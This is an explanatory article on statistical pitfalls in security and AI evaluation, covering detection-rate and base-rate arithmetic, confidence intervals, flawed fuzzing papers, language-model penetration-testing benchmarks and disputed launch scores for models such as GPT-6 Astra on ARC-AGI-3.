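Row B of the invented table reports three percentages from one test, but only two of them could stay the same on a real website. Each request in the test has one of four outcomes. If the request is malicious, the filter either flags it (a true positive) or misses it (a false negative). If it is harmless, the filter either flags it by mistake (a false positive) or lets it through (a true negative). Researchers call a table of these four counts a confusion matrix. If row B's detection and false-positive rates are exact, its matrix looks like this:

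| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 98 true positives | 2 false negatives | 100 |
| Harmless | 10 false positives | 990 true negatives | 1,000 |

The detection rate uses only the malicious requests (98 / 100), and the false-positive rate uses only the harmless ones (10 / 1,000). Precision uses the flagged requests of both kinds, so it depends on the mix of requests in the test, which had one malicious request for every ten harmless ones. Precision here is 98 / (98 + 10), or about 91%, rather than the 95% in the paper.

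### One malicious request in 1,000

Attacks are rare on most websites. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter flags 98% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 98 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 98 of its 1,097 alarms are right, so its precision is about 9%.

Precision is rd / (rd + (1 − r)f), where r is the share of requests that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The same filter's precision would be about 50% if one request in 100 were malicious and 1% if one in 10,000 were.

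Accuracy, the share of all requests that a filter classifies correctly, is misleading when malicious requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, the filter is 99.0% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

The base-rate fallacy here is to judge an alarm by its detection rate and ignore how rare attacks are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) examined its effect on systems that search a computer's activity logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two real intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20 and flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring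 the alarms long before that point, and he concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such systems.

He assumed these frequencies because good figures on real intrusions were hard to get, and the one in 1,000 used here is also an assumption. Readers can put their own figure into the formula. At one in 1,000, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be correct, and about 0.01% for nine in ten to be correct.

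A filter with 9% precision can still be useful if a person or a slower program checks its alarms, since they have only 1,097 requests to examine instead of 100,000. But this filter blocks what it flags, so every false alarm turns away a legitimate request.

### How much 98 out of 100 can show

The usual formula for the standard error gives the detection rate a 95% interval of 98% ± 2.7 points, which extends to an impossible 100.7%. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for small AI tests, simulated many tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

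For simple right-or-wrong scores, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, and it never goes below 0% or above 100%. Its formula is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 98 of 100, it gives 93.0% to 99.4%. The filter might therefore miss 7% of such attacks or only 0.6%, a more than tenfold difference for a website that receives many of them.

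The same formula gives an interval of 0.5% to 1.8% for the false-positive rate, which was 10 of 1,000. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) would fall from about 15% to 5% across that interval. It would change by less than one percentage point across the interval for the detection rate. Testing more harmless requests would therefore improve the precision estimate more than testing more attacks.

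Measuring the filter's false-positive rate precisely would take a lot of harmless requests. Even if the filter had flagged none of the 1,000 harmless requests, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, and only a quarter of its alarms might be correct.

### No failures in 50 attacks

The calculation behind that 0.3% also applies to row C, where the filter blocked all 50 attacks. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, the usual formula for standard error is useless here because it gives zero for a perfect score.

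Suppose instead that each attack has the same chance q of getting through. The chance that all 50 fail is (1 − q)⁵⁰. If q were 1%, this would happen about 61% of the time, so a perfect result would be no surprise. The 95% limit is the value of q at which it would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. So at 95% confidence, the test allows a filter that lets through more than one attack in 20. (This is a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval would reach 7.1%.)

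The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the limit at 3/n, which here is 3/50, or 6%. It works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. By the same rule, showing that fewer than 1% of attacks get through takes about 300 attacks without a failure.

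The limit is a pessimistic figure. If a rival filter let through 5 of 500 attacks, its estimated failure rate would be 1%, but comparing that with row C's 6% would mean comparing a best guess with a pessimistic limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on the rule, warns that mixing methods in this way leads to incoherent comparisons.

The calculation also assumes that the 50 attacks are independent. If row C's test used ten slightly different versions of each of five attacks, versions of the same attack may succeed or fail together. If they always do, the test contains only five independent trials, and the limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

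### Attackers choose their attacks

Even 50 independent attacks support the 5.8% limit only for attacks drawn from the same source, and an attacker can look for others. If the filter cannot read one encoding, attacks that use it may be a tiny share of all possible attacks, but an attacker who finds that encoding can use it every time.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 87% of the time. Many attackers will do better, because they can see which requests the filter blocked and adjust the next one.

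A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) describe how, after someone publishes a "Top 10" list of vulnerabilities, defenders fix those ten, attackers move to the ones that just missed the list, and the next list contains the replacements. A defence tested only on last year's list may score very well by stopping attacks that few people still use.

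Researchers have often broken defences reported as strong by designing tests specifically for them. Row C is still useful, since a filter that fails on known attacks is clearly inadequate. But it is evidence only about those attacks, and a claim about a determined attacker would need a different experiment.

### Test data that are too familiar or too easy

Training and test data can overlap by accident when authors split a collection at random without noticing that it contains copies. For example, an attack tool may have produced hundreds of requests that differ only in a number, so that almost every test request has a near-copy in the training data.

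Suppose 80 of row B's 100 malicious requests had copies in the training data, and the filter caught all 80. Since it caught 98 in total, it must have caught 18 of the other 20. Removing the 80 copied requests from the test lowers the detection rate from 98% to 90% and widens its 95% interval to between 70% and 97%.

The size of the drop depends on how much the filter relied on memorized examples. In an experiment by Evertz and colleagues, leaked test data raised F1 by about 0.1, which gives some idea of how much a corrected split might lower the score. A filter that had learned general signs of an attack would lose less.

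Overlap between training and test data can also make false-alarm rates misleadingly low. Axelsson discusses a 1998 evaluation in which intrusion detectors seemed to achieve low false-alarm rates. Their developers had earlier received training data very similar to the test data, so he did not think the evaluation had properly tested how well the detectors avoided false alarms.

Test data may also be easier than real traffic even if it doesn't overlap with the training data. If a script generated row B's harmless requests, most of them may be short and regular. On a programming forum, where visitors post code that looks much like an attack, the filter might flag far more than 1% of requests.

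### Fuzzing papers and the bugs they claim

Fuzzers are tools that search for bugs by running a program on generated inputs. Researchers usually compare them by the number of bugs found or by code coverage, the amount of the program's code that the inputs reach. In *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) identified 289 fuzzing papers published at seven leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, and read a random sample of 150 in detail.

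Of these papers, 26 used LAVA-M, a benchmark with artificial bugs that fuzzers find easily and that do not resemble real ones. Eight papers divided computing resources unequally, usually in favour of the new fuzzer, and eight gave the fuzzers different starting inputs. Another 45 did not make clear whether the starting inputs were the same.

Many authors also count CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, to show that their fuzzer works on real software. Schloegel and colleagues traced the 339 CVEs claimed by 35 randomly chosen papers:

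| Status of the CVE | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and fixed or at least acknowledged | 145 | 43% |
| Still reserved, with no public details | 88 | 26% |
| Ignored by the software's maintainers | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid, such as a duplicate or not a bug | 37 | 11% |

The 43% is a lower limit on the share of real bugs, since some of the reserved and ignored entries may be genuine. Excluding the reserved entries raises the share to 58%. In 18 of the 35 papers, every claimed CVE had been fixed, so the unfixed ones all came from the other 17. Still, CVE counts are a poor measure of success because researchers can request several CVEs for one bug or test software that its developers abandoned years ago.

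The statistics were weak for a method whose results vary by chance. Of the 150 papers, 94 (63%) contained no statistical test, 109 (73%) gave no measure of uncertainty, and 83 (55%) included at least one experiment with fewer than ten runs.

Too few runs can also make a statistically significant result impossible. The Mann-Whitney U test, the usual choice in this field, uses only the order of the results. Suppose one fuzzer covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 parts of a program in three runs, and another covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. There are 20 ways to divide six ranked results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups completely. Equally good fuzzers would therefore produce complete separation 10% of the time, so the test can never reach the usual 5% threshold with three runs each. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs and a test that uses the actual values,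 such as a permutation test.

A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter, so *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) advises authors to report a standardized effect size as well. One such measure is the chance that a random run of the new fuzzer beats a random run of the old one. Schloegel and colleagues found an effect size of any kind in only 18 papers.

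### Eight fuzzers tested again

They also tried to reproduce results from eight fuzzing papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any. These attempts show how the numbers went wrong, but not how often this happens in fuzzing papers generally, because they chose the eight after something in each evaluation caught their attention.

The FuzzJIT paper reported that its fuzzer covered 16% to 33% more code than an earlier one, Fuzzilli, in three JavaScript engines, the parts of web browsers that run code from web pages. In a new test by Schloegel and colleagues, FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less code than Fuzzilli. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli, but they could not confirm this because the FuzzJIT team did not reply.

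On one program, FishFuzz reached 8.44% more code than its rival when both were measured with a build made for FishFuzz, but 1.69% more with a standard build. The FishFuzz build inflated the lead because it also counted added checking code, which only FishFuzz had been rewarded for exploring.

MemLock looks for bugs that exhaust a program's memory. The paper does not mention that its experiments used a lowered memory limit for one test program, and the claimed crashes appeared only under that limit. MemLock also produced many more "unique crashes" than the older fuzzer AFL on three programs, but these came from three underlying bugs, while AFL found four.

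SoFi claimed seven vulnerabilities in widely used browser engines. The problem with this claim could be found without running anything, because the engines' developers had rejected all seven, six of them before the paper's submission deadline. Reviewers probably could not have checked this, because authors commonly hide bug numbers to keep a submission anonymous.

DARWIN still ranked above its rivals overall, but it was clearly ahead on only 4 of 18 programs, compared with 15 of 19 in the paper. It also did not perform significantly better than a version in which Schloegel and colleagues had replaced its main idea with random choices.

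### Later work on fuzzing

A ranking of fuzzers can change even when nobody has made a mistake. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues found nine comparisons from 2021 that used the same versions of 11 fuzzers and the same 22 programs, with about 20 runs each time. Ranked by median coverage, the fuzzers kept the same order on only one program. In some cases, a fuzzer came second in one comparison and ninth in another.

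Fixing the random seed does not prevent this. Many fuzzers spend more time on inputs that the program processes quickly, so a tiny delay can change which input comes next, and every later choice depends on that one.

Some changes in rank hardly matter. On a program that reads security certificates, the average coverage of five well-known fuzzers differed by less than 0.3%. On a network program, AFL reached about 100 regions of code and its successor AFL++ more than 4,400, a gap that ordinary variation would not reverse. Small leads are less certain. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to detect a lead with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing it. If the standard deviation of a fuzzer's coverage is 5% of its mean, detecting a 10% lead takes about 10 runs of each fuzzer, a 5% lead takes 27, and a 2% lead takes 145.

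In hardware fuzzing, which tests processor designs, researchers who cannot get the code of a fuzzer they want to compare against often rebuild it from its published description, according to *ARCUS* (2026). Teams have then reported very different results for what is supposed to be the same fuzzer.

Fuzzer developers rarely adopt published improvements. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) surveyed 405 papers and found 60 that extended AFL or AFL++, few of which had made it into the main tool. The main barriers included irreproducible results, complicated software dependencies and limited practical benefit, so even a real gain may not be worth adding.

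### Language models as attackers

Some security papers measure attacks instead of defences. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers, published between 2023 and early 2025, on using language models for penetration testing, which means authorised attacks on a computer system to find its weaknesses. The papers describe 18 prototypes and their test environments. The models are now old, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, but the flaws in the tests do not depend on the model.

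How many teams released their test environment depends on what counts as a release. The review's overview table lists 13 of the 18 teams' environments as released, but many of these reuse public hacking exercises, some of which require a paid account. Among the environments that researchers built themselves, according to the review's text, only one was public, two more could be rebuilt from their lists of known vulnerabilities, and three had only rough descriptions. This conflicts with the table, which lists more self-built environments as released.

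The tests were much simpler than a real attack. All but two targeted a single computer rather than a network, and none included a defender who responded. Real exploits are also less reliable than test cases suggest. For example, the Windows exploit EternalBlue often fails and can crash the target, which ends the attack.

Success rates can also hide a lack of variety in the attacks. In one of their early experiments, Happe and Cito used a practice machine with several weaknesses, and the language models always took the same easy route. They later built a separate machine for each type of weakness, so that a success on one was evidence about that type.

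Language models may also have read the solutions during training. Some teams guard against this by using only vulnerabilities published after a model's training cutoff. That excludes the older flaws that are common on company networks, and attackers sometimes circulate an exploit before the flaw is announced, so a model may still have seen it. Happe and Cito suggest giving every copy of the test its own usernames, passwords and file names, and adding canaries, unique strings that make it easier to detect whether a model has trained on the test.

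Weak baselines can also make these systems look better. Papers often compare them with ZAP, a program that scans websites for vulnerabilities. One of ZAP's automatic modes stops after a minute by default, so authors who leave that setting unchanged are barely testing ZAP.

Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model. They took that number from the average in the papers they reviewed, not from a calculation of what five runs can show. A system that succeeds in all five runs could still fail up to 45% of the time, the same limit as for five independent attacks in row C.

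### What a security table should state

Readers first need to know what the attacker can do. An attacker who sends only one request is far easier to stop than one who can keep trying and see every decision the filter makes. The paper should also say whether the attacker knows how the filter works or has a copy to practise on.

They also need to know how often the filter blocks legitimate requests, because a filter that blocked every request would score 50 of 50 in row C. Axelsson notes that a detector that flags more events will catch more intrusions but also raise more false alarms. Authors should therefore measure both rates at the same setting, and it is unclear from row C whether its setting was the one used in row B.

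The table below shows how the invented authors could have filled the gaps. Its details are invented too.

| What to state | Rows B and C now | A fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Nothing | Can send unlimited requests and see which ones the filter blocks; has no copy of the filter |
| Choice of test cases | 1,000 benign and 100 malicious requests in row B; nothing in row C | Harmless requests recorded on two shopping websites after training ended; malicious requests from 12 attack tools, none of them used in training |
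| Number of trials | Totals only | Row B: 98 of 100 detected, 95% interval 93.0% to 99.4%. Row C: 50 of 50 blocked, consisting of ten versions of each of five attacks |
| Cost to normal use | 1% false-positive rate in row B; nothing in row C | Same setting in both rows; 10 of 1,000 harmless requests blocked; about 9% of alarms right if one request in 1,000 is malicious |

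## Claims to have reached or beaten a benchmark

Row D of the invented table lists the filter's score as 97.43%, "surpassing" a published 96.8%. Even if both numbers are accurate, "surpassing" is justified only if they measure the same thing, and the only detail the authors give is the number of cases. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, advises policymakers to ask exactly what someone is claiming about a system, what the benchmark tested, and what evidence connects the two.

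### What the claim has to specify

A benchmark's name is rarely enough to identify the test, because its maintainers may correct or replace cases. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, labels one test of computer use "OSWorld 2.0 (v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score)". The label gives the version, the subset (tasks that work without internet access) and the metric. Row D has no such label, and its 500 cases may be only part of the benchmark. If the full benchmark has 2,000 cases and the filter gets 95% of the other 1,500 right, the filter's overall score is 95.6%, below the published 96.8%.

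Papers sometimes use one name for different metrics. Fayolle and colleagues found this in papers on covert channels, which secretly pass data between programs through a processor's behaviour. Some papers calculate the error rate by comparing the sent and received bits position by position. Others count the fewest changes, insertions and deletions that turn one message into the other. Suppose a program sends 10101010, but the receiver misses the first bit and picks up a stray 1 at the end, so it reads 01010101. Every position is wrong, so the first method gives an error rate of 100%. The second method counts two errors in eight bits, one lost and one extra, which gives 25%.

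Benchmark comparisons also depend on how many attempts each model gets. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra leads by 30 to 32 points when both models get the same number of attempts, but its four-attempt score is 43 points above Sol's single-attempt score. Repeated attempts might also explain row D's 97.43%, which is impossible for a single run of 500 cases. Seven such runs with a total of 3,410 right answers would average that score.

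A claim that an AI matches humans needs a definition of human-level performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI scores 100% if it finishes every level in that many actions or fewer. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. An AI that scored 60% on those games would beat the average tester but fall far short of the official human baseline.

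Readers also need to know who scored the system and when. Only 8 of the 40 model reports in Türkoğlu's study included any third-party evaluation. Claims to hold a record also go out of date quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported on 24 July that Anthropic's model had the highest score on ARC-AGI-3, 30.2%, but Astra overtook it within six weeks. ARC Prize was short of time and tested Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort, so the model may have been capable of a higher score.

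### The best of several tries

Authors can raise a score without improving the system by testing it several times and reporting the best result. Suppose the filter always gets 476 of row D's 500 cases right, always gets 8 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 16. It would average 484 right, or 96.8%, which is the published score.

| Number of runs | Best score, on average |
|---|---|
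| 1 | 96.8% |
| 3 | 97.1% |
| 5 | 97.3% |
| 10 | 97.4% |
| 20 | 97.5% |

A single run would score above 96.8% about 40% of the time. With ten runs, at least one would do so more than 99% of the time, and the best would typically score close to row D's 97.43%. A paper that reported only the best run would show a 0.6-point lead, even though the two systems are equally good.

Trying several configurations has the same effect and is harder to detect. Suppose the filter now gives the same answers every time, and the authors try ten wordings of its instructions. The wordings are equally good in general, and chance decides which of the 16 borderline cases each one gets right. The best of the ten will again score about 97.4%, but this time anyone who reruns it on the same 500 cases will get the same score, so the lead disappears only on new cases. Authors can avoid this by choosing the wording on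 separate development cases and using the test cases once.

The increase is larger if authors keep the best attempt at each case instead of the best whole run. With four attempts per case, the filter would get an average of 15 of the 16 uncertain cases right at least once, for a score of 98.2%. That score is useful when someone can tell which attempt succeeded, for example because a program passes its tests. A website cannot use the filter that way, because it has to block or allow each request without knowing the right answer.

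In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues openly describe a selection rule of this kind. They built a harness called Schema and first ran the public games with one model or effort setting. If a game scored below 80, they played it again with another model or a higher setting and kept the better score. They reported 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Selection cannot explain most of the gain, since Sol had scored only 13.3% on the same games with the official harness. But the last few points are hard to interpret, because some of them may come from a luckier second try.

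### Copied scores, untuned rivals and chosen subsets

The 96.8% in row D, like the 2.9 ms in row A, was copied from another paper, which may have used a different version of the benchmark. Türkoğlu found such copying in 22 of 40 model reports. The Mistral 7B team was among the few that reran every rival model, using its own test program.

Fayolle and colleagues describe covert channels whose speeds are not meaningfully comparable. One paper reports tens of kilobytes per second in a realistic cloud setting, with strong error correction and no observable errors. Others report speeds from controlled laboratory tests, where the channels may run faster because they tolerate more errors. A table that lists only speeds can make the more reliable channel look worse.

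Rerunning a rival system doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because authors know their own system best and have more reason to tune it. Suppose tuning would add one point to either system in row D, taking the filter from 96.4% to 97.4% and the rival from 96.8% to 97.8%. If the authors tune only the filter, they report a win, although the rival scores higher when both systems are tuned equally.

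A benchmark setting can also lower the score of a company's own older model. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. According to a footnote, the benchmark's limit of 300 turns had lowered Sol's score, and Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's original score but 3.4 times its higher one.

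Authors sometimes make a broad claim that only part of their evidence supports. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but Astra has the highest score in only three of the six rows of the post's coding table. Claude Fable 5 leads in two rows and Claude Opus 5 in one, by about a point or less. Such small leads are weak evidence that either Claude model is better at coding, but the table does not establish that Astra is the best.

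Scores in the same table may also come from tests run under different conditions. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own models and says this made little difference. The scores it lists for Anthropic's Fable models come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. This probably raised Anthropic's scores, because safeguards can make a model refuse such tasks.

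### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the Astra post on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon. The company declined to explain why, but said the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies for Fortune and found several scores had changed, some of them more than once. The last column below comes from a later version of the post.

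| Test | Model | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
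| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Lowering the FrontierMath scores for Fable 5.1 and Sol briefly widened Astra's lead in mathematics, but raising the HealthBench scores for two Claude models narrowed its lead in health.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because these details tend to change in the last days before a launch. He would still like companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

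Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical. Forlini quotes them on "benchmaxxing", in which companies rerun tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They said this could be done very quickly and was better for marketing. They also criticised the system card, the technical document OpenAI published with the model, for not even giving the number of items in the hallucination test.

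Fable 5.1's three FrontierMath scores match 36, 32 and 34 right answers out of 41, so the drop of nearly ten points would amount to four questions. The changes therefore fit OpenAI's explanation better than the size of the drop suggests. The hallucination rates are harder to judge. Astra's and Sol's rates fell and rose together, which suggests that the test or its scoring changed, but outsiders cannot confirm that from two percentages. OpenAI later reversed both changes, so they are weak evidence that it was deliberately keeping the most flattering results.

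OpenAI has been less consistent about Sol's ExploitBench score. It told Forlini that it might restore the 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The later version restored the 5.5%, but the footnote attributes that score to a turn limit that customers would not face.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The choice of harness made a much larger difference than any of these revisions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, ran its own tests of Astra on games outside the public set and published every result.

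| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories, a process OpenAI calls compaction. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

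OpenAI had argued for these two settings in July. It found that the official harness threw away Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex use the same settings, so OpenAI considers the result closer to real use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

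Both positions are reasonable. A customer choosing a product may care most about what Astra can do with OpenAI's own features, while a researcher comparing models needs to test them all in the same harness.

OpenAI's launch table listed 99.9%, with a footnote about the harness and a note that all scores were "the maximum at any effort". The draft OpenAI had sent to journalists listed 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches ARC Prize's result at high effort. The best of the six effort levels scored only about 1.6 points above their average, whereas changing the harness raised Astra's best score by 37 points.

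Readers saw 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, but the footnote did not mention that the rivals' scores came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an enormous improvement, and admits that TNW had printed the mixed comparison too. ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 only at high effort, so the closest match is Astra's 54.8%.

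TNW also reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% result to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize, which did not make that claim, called Astra's results a major milestone and a step change in capability, but noted that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

ARC Prize has since adopted a policy of reporting and labelling results from the two harnesses separately. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, so Astra's 99.9% was the record for at most eleven weeks. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a provider adapter.

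### How many public claims outsiders can check

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers in 2026, using a six-field rubric to assess whether outsiders could reproduce each claim from the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what was needed to repeat the evaluation.

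Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its percentage is imprecise. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from 13% to 33%. The claims that outsiders could not check may still be true, since the audit assessed only whether they could be checked.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule studied a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards (short documents that describe a model) on the sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. For safety claims alone, the figures were 26.3% and 28.1%. Mahule's higher overall percentage does not show that these documents were better than the ones Chaudhury audited, because a claim can be well supported without giving outsiders everything they need to reproduce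 it.

### Compliant with a standard, or validated under it

In computer security, a claim may be about meeting a standard rather than reaching a score. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs operations such as encryption. When a vendor calls its product "FIPS 140-3 compliant", it usually means that the vendor itself believes the product meets the standard. "Validated" means that an accredited laboratory tested a particular module, and NIST and its Canadian partner agency reviewed the results and issued a certificate.

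Readers can check a claim of validation in a few minutes, because NIST keeps a public, searchable list of certificates. Each entry names the vendor, the module and its version, the security level (1 to 4), the platforms the laboratory tested it on, and whether the certificate is still active. The version matters because a vendor may have changed the module since the test. If the list has no matching entry, the vendor's claim of compliance may still be correct, because validation can take a long time. NIST publishes a separate list of modules under review.

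A certificate covers only the module. Suppose the filter in the invented table uses a validated encryption library to read encrypted web requests. A paper can claim that the filter contains a validated module, but not that the whole filter is validated. The certificate also provides no evidence for rows B and C, because the laboratory tested the encryption, not attack detection.

### A version of row D that others could verify

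The authors of row D could replace "surpassing" with a claim that gives readers enough information to check it. The benchmark's name, the dates and the other added details here are invented:

> On 12 and 13 May 2026, we ran version 1.2 of our filter and version 3.0 of the earlier system on all 500 test cases of ReqBench 2.1. The filter classified 487 cases correctly (97.4%), and the earlier system classified 484 correctly (96.8%, the same as its published score). We used the benchmark's own harness and scoring script, version 1.4. We tried ten alarm thresholds for each system on the 300 development cases, chose the best, and then ran each system once on the test cases. On 13 May, 96.8% was the highest score on the public leaderboard. Our score is three cases higher, too small a difference to show that our filter is more accurate. We have released all 1,000 answers and a script that recalculates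 both scores.

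## Whether developers' scores agree with independent tests

The two main comparisons of developers' AI scores with outside tests reached different results, but both can be right because they compared very different things. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, with its own runs and found no significant difference for any model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 100,000 public results. When different organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale about half the time.

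### Eight models on one science test

Epoch AI chose each developer's best performer among the models it had tested. It subtracted its score from the published one and divided the difference by its own standard error. The result, z, must be above 1.96 or below −1.96 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. For Llama 4 Maverick, z is (69.8 − 67.0) / 2.8, or 1.00.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error (points) | z |
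|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −1.00 |

This is good evidence against gross inflation, since ten extra points would have stood out, but it doesn't rule out inflation of a few points. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by 3.9 to 6.3 points to count as significant, so a score three points above Epoch AI's would not have met that threshold for any of these developers.

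Comparing the two sets of results question by question could also have detected smaller gaps. The 3.2-point standard error for DeepSeek R1 comes from the usual formula for a score of 71.7% on 198 questions. That formula includes variation from the choice of questions, even though both parties used the same ones.

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were above Epoch AI's, and the average gap over all seven was 1.1 points. If scores were equally likely to fall on either side, at least six of the seven would fall on the same side one time in eight. The sizes of the gaps are slightly stronger evidence, because the 95% interval for the average, 0.2 to 2.1 points, excludes zero. But the evidence is suggestive at most, since it covers only seven hand-picked models on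 one test. A developer could also gain a point honestly by knowing which settings suit its model.

### A hundred thousand public results

By June 2026, Reuel and colleagues had collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their main percentages have different denominators:

| Finding | Counted out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party reported a score | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark | 98.2% |
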